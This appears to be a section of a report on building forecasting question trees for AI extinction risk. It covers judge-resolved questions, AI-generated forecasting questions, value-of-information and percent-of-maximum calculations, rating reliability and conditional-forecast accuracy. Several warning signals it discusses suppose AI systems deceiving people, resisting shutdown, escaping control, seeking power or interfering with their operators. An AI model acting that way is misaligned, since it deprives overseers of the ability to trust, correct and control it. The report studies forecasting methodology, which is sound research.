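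### Panels and named judges

When a question writer couldn't find anything to measure, the team often relied on a particular person's opinion. One expert's signal was an AI with the planning ability and strategic awareness that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had defined in his work on AI risk. The question settles as "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such an AI exists. Another question depends partly on whether Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how AI models work internally, thinks progress in that field has been better than at least 80% of the outcomes he expected.

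Asking a named person to settle a question can preserve a meaning that no statistic captures, and asking Carlsmith whether an AI meets his own definition is more faithful than any benchmark. But forecasters then have to predict the person's judgment as well as events in the world. Someone who is sure that an AI meeting the definition will exist may still doubt that Carlsmith will be 90% confident of it. In the question for Olah, which is due to be settled in 2027, he would also be judging his own field, and his expectations are useful as a standard only if somebody wrote them down.

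Panels reduce the reliance on one person, but someone still has to choose and convene them. For one signal set in 2070, people nominated by the 2022 leadership of a charitable foundation would have to judge how hard AI alignment had turned out to be. Organizations can also close before a question is settled. A question for 2030 calls for a survey to assess the alignment work of six groups, and one of them, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, closed in 2024.

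Measurements also go out of date. For the question of whether aligned AGI exists by 2070, the team defined AGI partly by an average score of 90% on a 57-subject test. The largest GPT-3 model had scored 43.9%. Leading models now pass 90%, so this part of the definition no longer separates AGI from an ordinary chatbot, whereas a panel could have raised the threshold.

There are less drastic ways to use judgment. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, which comes from a later FRI project, relies on a study by a regional Federal Reserve bank. If necessary, an expert panel chooses a similar study, but it doesn't estimate the share itself. Another Manifold question asked whether any AI was known to have resisted being shut down by the end of 2024. Its creator promised to use their best judgment and listed beforehand what they would consider, such as how widely the relevant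 people accepted that an incident had happened. They resolved it as "no" on time. For a signal like ZD30, a published list of considerations and a replaceable judge might work better than three rigid alternatives.

### Signals that nobody finished

The published total of 75 questions includes 15 signals that have no final text, so the team finished only 60. It set three aside because they were too similar to others, and ran out of time for at least one more. Some were too vague for anyone to turn into a question that can be settled. For example, one expert imagined a weapon that nobody has yet conceived of, and another imagined a future in which the economy is "getting crazy".

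The most regrettable gap is the lack of a question about one signal for 2030, that it becomes common for AI agents trained in normal ways to take mild power-seeking or self-preserving actions, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their operators. Such a trend would be better evidence than the single case ZD30 depends on, which may be a fluke or a generous reading of a test. A question about the trend is harder to write because someone has to define "common". A writer could fix a set of tests in advance and require, for example, that the leading models of three companies misbehave in at least 5% of runs. The tests would become outdated, and models might learn to recognize them, but the question would still be closer to the expert's concern than one about a single report.

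### Questions written by AI

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, show that AI agents can now do much of this work. They gave agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had them do web research and draft questions. Other agents refined the 14,073 drafts and checked each for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle it. The researchers kept only the questions with the top rating on all three checks and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

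Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of these AI-written questions were clear enough to settle. The figure comes from a forecaster who checked 100 of them by hand and found three that should be cancelled, one because a government shutdown had stopped the publication of data. They estimate that Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8%. But when outside forecasters judged 149 of the AI's questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

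The system could also discard nine out of ten drafts and keep whatever was easy to settle, whereas a question in a tree project has to capture the signal the expert chose in the interview. A strict filter for clarity would probably have removed the inadequate response from CX30 as well.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because all the questions had to be settled between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Institutions, data sources and the meanings of words had only a few months to change, so we can't use these results to check whether a question for 2050 will hold up. Bosse and colleagues also found it especially hard to verify that something obscure had not happened, and several of the experts' signals are of this kind, such as no progress in understanding how AI models work. Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions for future work.

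For now, such agents are best used in a tree project to support the human writer. They could produce ten versions of a signal in a few minutes, check each for false positives and false negatives, and search the news and the labs' publications for anything that already satisfies one of them. The expert could then pick one of the versions that pass these checks and give new probabilities for it.

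## Measuring how informative the signals are

An interview project produces more warning signals than anyone can follow. The FRI researchers had 75 questions and wanted to know which answers would be most informative about the risk of extinction. They asked forecasters how likely the event in each question was and what the risk would be if it happened, then combined the two answers into one number, the *value of information* (VOI).

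### From two forecasts to one number

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer to another question. A warning signal either occurs or doesn't, and either result would change the person's probability of extinction. VOI is the average size of that change, weighted by how likely the person considers each result.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change. McCaslin and colleagues use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which comes from a common rule for scoring forecasts. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Suppose a person has just moved from 10% to 25%. The divergence is how much better they now expect to score by reporting 25% instead of 10%. For a probability that moves from p to q, it is

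D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in *bits*. One bit is what a person learns by seeing how a fair coin has landed. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × D(if c happens) + P(not c) × D(if it doesn't)

The most anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, as if an oracle had announced whether AI will cause extinction. This is worth the *entropy* of the baseline, a standard measure of uncertainty:

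H = P(U) × log(1/P(U)) + (1 − P(U)) × log(1/(1 − P(U)))

Dividing VOI by H gives the *percent of maximum* (POM), which is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove.

Lena, the invented expert, started at 10% and gave an AI escape a 30% chance, with a risk of 25% after an escape and 3.6% without one. Her figures give

D(escape) = 0.25 × log(0.25/0.10) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.90) = 0.133 bits

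D(no escape) = 0.036 × log(0.036/0.10) + 0.964 × log(0.964/0.90) = 0.043 bits

VOI = 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.7 × 0.043 = 0.070 bits

H = 0.1 × log(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits

POM = 0.070/0.469 = 15%

More than two fifths of this value comes from the case in which no AI escapes.

An interviewer can't do this by hand during a call, although FRI has published a calculator. The shortcut of multiplying an event's probability by the percentage points it would add to the risk is good enough for dropping weak ideas, but it can put close contenders in a different order. These are the three events used earlier to illustrate the shortcut, all for someone with a 10% baseline:

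| Probability of the event | Risk if it happens | Shortcut score | POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 4.5 | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 4.0 | 19% |
| 60% | 12% | 1.2 | 1% |

The second event ranks first on POM because the divergence grows faster than the change in probability, so POM gives higher scores to rare events with large effects. Dai and colleagues note that measures of a question's usefulness can rank the same questions differently.

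The divergence counts news as informative even when it leaves a person less certain. If an AI escapes, for example, Lena moves closer to even odds and her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. The divergence counts this alarming news as 0.133 bits of information, whereas a measure of lost uncertainty would count it as negative. Dai and colleagues prove that the two measures agree on average over both possible answers. The measures differ for a "yes" alone, although a technical note by McCaslin and colleagues equates them there.

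### How one person put a signal first

The highest-rated signal for 2030 among the superforecasters was CX30, about AI systems shutting people out of parts of ordinary life. One superforecaster had a baseline of 0.1%, gave CX30 a 0.5% chance, and said it would raise the risk to 10%. The same calculation gives:

| | Lena and the AI escape | The superforecaster and CX30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 0.1% |
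| Probability of the signal | 30% | 0.5% |
| Risk if it happens | 25% | 10% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 3.6% | 0.05% |
| VOI | 0.070 bits | 0.0029 bits |
| Maximum (H) | 0.469 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| POM | 15% | 25% |

In bits, Lena expects to learn about 24 times as much as the superforecaster. The superforecaster has the higher POM because someone almost certain that extinction won't happen has little uncertainty to remove. McCaslin and colleagues chose POM partly for this reason, since raw VOI would give people with low baselines hardly any influence on the ranking.

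The group's average POM for CX30 was 3.55%. Eight people answered, so their scores add up to about 28 percentage points, and 25 of those came from this one person. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would have ranked CX30 about fifth of the eight questions for 2030. Three of those seven said the event would not change their estimate, and one said it would lower it.

The group's other averages for CX30 are inconsistent with each other. The average probability of the event was 16%, and the average update factor was 13.4, but an event with a 16% chance can multiply the risk by at most 6.25. The average factor is this high because one person's factor was 100, while the other seven people's factors averaged about 1.

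POM is also very sensitive to small changes in answers like these. If the superforecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, their POM would have been 0.9%, and the group's average would have fallen to about 0.5%. In a quicker survey two months earlier, the same person's answers to the same question gave a POM of 1.8%. People often have trouble expressing very small probabilities, so it is risky to base a ranking on one such answer.

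McCaslin and colleagues checked the 25% answer and concluded that it was a genuine opinion, not a misplaced decimal point. They defend keeping it in the average because an outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger population. That is a good reason not to delete the answer, but readers also need to see the median next to the average. With a group this small, the organizers can also ask the respondent to explain the answer.

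The researchers also reported a second measure, which compares each rating with the same person's other ratings, so people who tend to give extreme answers have less influence. On this measure, CX30 falls to third place for 2030. The question of whether scientists consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap comes first, although nobody gave it a POM above 5.2%. It was the signal the superforecasters most agreed was informative.

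### What the two groups found informative

The ratings came in two stages. In the first, the eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the five stand-ins for the experts ranked their favorites. The researchers kept 11 of the interview questions and added the most popular AI question on Metaculus for the period up to 2030 and for the period after it. Most of the 11 had scored well with one group or the other, but they drew two at random from questions both groups had ranked in the bottom half, to check whether the screening worked.

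In the second stage, the superforecasters rated all 13 questions, and the 11 experts rated three or six each. The superforecasters' average baseline was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

| Signal | Year | Superforecasters' average POM | Experts' average POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or jobs (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
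| Scientists consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively (ZD30) | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| An AI arms race has no clear leader | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI (ZA50) | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity recovers | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.12% |
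| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| AI spending is huge, alignment is hard and politicians ignore it | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

These numbers are low compared with Lena's 15%. Even an event with a 30% chance and an update factor of 1.89, the average in the interviews, would have a POM of about 5% for someone who starts at 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, at least half the people in each group had some question that was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle. The institute says it is hard to tell whether this is a lot, because nobody had applied such measures to AI questions before.

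The groups differed most over alignment. The experts' highest-rated signal was that no aligned AGI exists by 2070. They gave this a 46% chance, and much of its value presumably comes from what they would learn if it proved false, since a powerful AI that passed tests of its goals would remove one of their main fears. The superforecasters ranked the same signal seventh of 13. They rated signals about concrete harms and the means to cause them higher. Their highest-rated question, about AI killing more than a million people, scored 6.34%, but the experts never rated it.

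McCaslin and colleagues suggest that skeptics see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people will solve when they need to, so they learn little from news about its progress. They also list four questions on which the groups had nearly opposite opinions. The pathogen question, for instance, ranked fourth among the superforecasters and 12th among the experts. But with so few raters, these differences could be noise. Like the interviews, the ratings can't separate the effect of being worried about AI from that of being a trained forecaster.

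The adversarial collaboration found a similar split, but this is not independent confirmation. All eight superforecasters took part in both studies, and the researchers recruited the experts for the ratings from the list of candidates for the collaboration.

CX30 and ZA50 were among the six or seven most informative questions for both groups, so they are reasonable candidates for signals that both would take seriously. But a signal can be informative to both groups without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also used a related measure, the *value of discrimination*. It estimates how much knowing the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people, and it is negative if the answer would drive them further apart. CX30 had scored highest on this measure in the screening for 2030.

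The experts' average POM was 5.9% for the later questions and 0.63% for those for 2030. This difference was one of the few statistically significant results (p = .043), and it held up when the researchers removed any one question or person. It is discouraging for anyone who wants early warnings, because the experts expect to learn the most from events that nobody can check until at least the 2040s. The superforecasters saw little difference between the two periods.

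### The comparison with popular questions

Interviews take far more resources than picking questions from a website, so McCaslin and colleagues tested whether they produced better questions. They chose ten AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, mainly by how many people had forecast them. Two of the ten were the Metaculus questions from the main survey. Seven superforecasters rated the other eight in a supplementary survey, along with two interview questions that the screening had eliminated.

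Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The highest-scoring popular question, whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, had an average POM of 0.28%. Two other popular questions, whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether an AI will make a full-length film on request, scored 0.00%. On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 40 (p = .025). The later interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

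A few extreme ratings inflate both ratios. If the superforecaster with the 25% had rated CX30 as the other seven did, the ratio for 2030 would have been about six. For the later dates, leaving out the question about a million deaths reduces the ratio from eleven to between four and five. That question was one of two that the researchers brought back after the screening. Both had high average screening scores, so adding them helped the interview set, but the interview questions would still have scored much higher without them.

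The more serious problem is that the researchers chose the two sets of questions differently. They picked most of the interview questions partly because someone thought them informative, but they picked the platform questions for their popularity. The two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half averaged 0.14%, close to the 0.12% average for the ten popular platform questions. Two questions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that much of the interview questions' advantage may come from screening. A fairer test would screen all 265 platform questions the researchers had collected and compare the best of them with the best interview questions.

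McCaslin and colleagues reply that nobody should be surprised if a deliberate search for informative questions beats sites that don't select for them. They still consider the result useful because it shows people who rely on forecasts that such a search can be worthwhile. They add that they collected the ratings before developing POM, so nobody could have been aiming for a high score. They describe the exercise as a demonstration of methods and ask readers not to give the ratings too much weight.

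Experts might have judged the popular questions differently, but they rated only two of them. One, a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test, came last among the experts' questions for 2030. The other, whether a machine will outscore graduate students on a broad test before 2040, ranked third of all the questions the experts rated, with an average POM of 4.19%. The superforecasters gave it 0.14%.

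The interviews may also turn up ideas nobody else has written down, an advantage that POM doesn't measure. Tegan McCaslin compared 31 of the experts' signals about alignment with the platforms' questions and found that existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two. The platforms had almost nothing about how AI developers themselves regard the problem. McCaslin had also led almost half of the interviews, so an outsider should repeat the comparison.

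### Would the same people give the same ratings again?

Once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount in either group. So the order of the questions in the table is only a rough guide, and it could easily change with different raters or even with the same raters on another day.

The two surveys of superforecasters give some idea of how much a person's ratings can change. In the quick screening, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep learning revenue gave answers that implied a POM of zero. Two months later, with 20 minutes to think, the group ranked it second for 2030. Across all the questions for 2030, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.03, which is practically no relationship. The superforecaster who later put CX30 at 25% had originally given the pathogen question 43%,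 then reduced it to 1.2%. The wording of CX30 had not changed between the surveys, but the wording of the pathogen question had, because its first version still had blanks for the virus's contagiousness and deadliness.

For the later dates, the correlation was 0.99, but one extreme rating of the question about a million deaths appeared in both surveys and probably accounts for most of it. For the other questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

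McCaslin and colleagues say that one-minute forecasts may be less reliable than considered ones, and that news in the intervening months may have changed some people's minds. Both explanations are plausible. But the quick forecasts determined which questions people later considered carefully. If the first ratings for 2030 don't predict the second, the screening may have discarded better questions than it kept.

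The stand-ins who ranked questions on the experts' behalf did worse than chance for 2030. Their rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' POMs. One of the two questions chosen at random from the bottom half, about AI buying goods and services, came second among the experts. The researchers conclude that many of the discarded 2030 questions might have scored better than those they kept. The stand-ins did moderately well for the later dates.

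A project with limited time could spend longer screening fewer questions, say 25 questions at four or five minutes each instead of 75 at one minute. It could also have everyone rate a handful of the questions again a month later. The second round would take each person less than an hour and would show how much to trust the ranking.

### Expecting to learn something is different from learning it

VOI is a person's own forecast of how much they will learn, and that forecast can be wrong. An expert may be sure that a deadly AI accident would double their estimate, but then explain it away as an ordinary software failure when one happens. Another expert may say that only a catastrophe would change their mind, but then change it after talking with a colleague.

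Dai and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of AI-written questions by using real changes in market prices. They calculate the divergence between the average price for the day before an event and the average for the day after. They can't calculate VOI for a single question this way, because each question gets only one of its two possible answers. If an AI escapes in 2029, nobody will find out what Lena would have thought in 2030 without an escape. But the average over many questions is a fair estimate of the average VOI if market prices behave like rational beliefs. They seem to, since the average price after an event was almost exactly the average price before it, as it should be if traders are not predictably wrong.

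One of their examples shows how much a question's wording can affect its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, a prediction market gave odds on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Five models proposed questions that an arrest would settle. When police arrested two suspects, the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and these questions scored 0.135 bits. Another model's question was whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. The charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted, so this question scored 0.002 bits. Among pairs of very similar questions that each had a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds. FRI's raters likewise judged only one wording of each signal, and a slightly different threshold for CX30 might have changed its place in the ranking.

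A signal can also change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. Dai and colleagues gave three other language models the answers to the proposed questions and asked them to forecast the markets' outcomes. Questions from the two models that had moved the markets most also improved these forecasts most. But the questions from GPT-5.4, which ranked third at moving the markets, improved the forecasts only slightly on one measure and not at all on another. Many of its best-scoring questions were about public announcements and statements of intent, which move prices but may be weak evidence of what will happen. Similarly, an AI warning sign such as a company's alarming press release might change many people's estimates of the risk without giving them much evidence about it.

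McCaslin and colleagues propose to survey their participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, and to compare their new estimates with the ones they had predicted. If there has been no escape by then, Lena's estimate should be close to 3.6%, unless other news has changed her mind. One person's result would mean little, but the effects of unrelated news should partly cancel out over many people and signals. The interviews also produced a few questions for 2026 and 2027, so a small version of this check could begin now, although the forecasters spent only about a minute on each question.

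### How accurate are forecasts like these?

Even someone who predicts their own reactions perfectly may have a poor understanding of AI. Evidence about this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which asked 169 people 172 questions, 38 of which had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

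However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. This supports combining the judgments of as many raters as possible, but the tree study had only four to eight per question.

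Both groups underestimated AI in particular:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

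This matters for the signals because VOI depends on how likely a person thinks an event is. If superforecasters consider an advance in AI nearly impossible, they will give it a low POM even if it is about to happen. However, all four outcomes are about what AI can do, so they don't show whether the same people would also underestimate how often AI does harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. If the most accurate short-range forecasters had agreed about extinction, their ratings could have counted for more. The results so far don't show whether the experts' 16.8% or the superforecasters' 0.25% is nearer the truth, or whose list of signals to prefer. More questions will be settled in 2030.

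Forecasts over several decades are even harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of political question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. Forecasting to 2070 means looking almost twice as far ahead, in a field that changes faster than most.

### The record of conditional forecasts

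A tree also depends on people being able to say how their forecast would change if another event happened. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such conditional forecasts are accurate, and that their own team often finds them difficult to make.

*Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes one of the few tests on real events. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, where its author worked and which also funded the tree study, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to predict five American statistics, both if Donald Trump won that year's election and if he didn't. When the figures for 2022 came in, only two of the five forecasts, for economic output and the stock market, did better than treating every possible value as equally likely. The forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 deaths from COVID-19, and the actual number was about 750,000.

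The forecasters expected a Trump victory to make a noticeable difference to only two of the statistics, COVID-19 deaths and the country's rank in a happiness survey. They expected a happiness rank of 19.9 if he won and 18.4 if he didn't, and the actual rank was 15. The error was more than twice the difference between the two forecasts, and for deaths it was about 13 times the difference. The author argues that when a method's usual error is larger than the difference it predicts, the difference is more likely to be noise.

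This argument is reasonable but may be too harsh. The forecasters missed waves of infection that would probably have come under either president. An error like this raises or lowers both forecasts together, so the difference between them could still be about right. But Trump lost, so the forecasts for a Trump victory can't be scored. The author also doubts that these statistics were a good test, because presidents may have little effect on most of them.

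The experiment by Dai and colleagues is more encouraging, though its forecasters were language models. On their own, the three models had an average Brier score of 0.198, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gives 0.25. When the researchers told them how the best model's questions would be settled, the average improved to 0.176. So the models could make some use of a supposed future event to improve a forecast. But the events were at most a month away and the answers were true, whereas a person building a tree must also imagine events that never happen.

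FRI has tested conditional trees on baseball games, but the 2024 report gives no results and only mentions the test as something for future work to examine. Before a game, a forecaster could estimate how likely the home team is to win, how likely it is to lead after three innings, and how likely it is to win if it does. Baseball suits this kind of test because the outcomes would be known the same evening, and over a few hundred games both branches would occur often enough to score. Success at baseball wouldn't prove that anyone can do the same for AI in 2050, but failure would be a good reason to expect little from forecasters' trees about AI.
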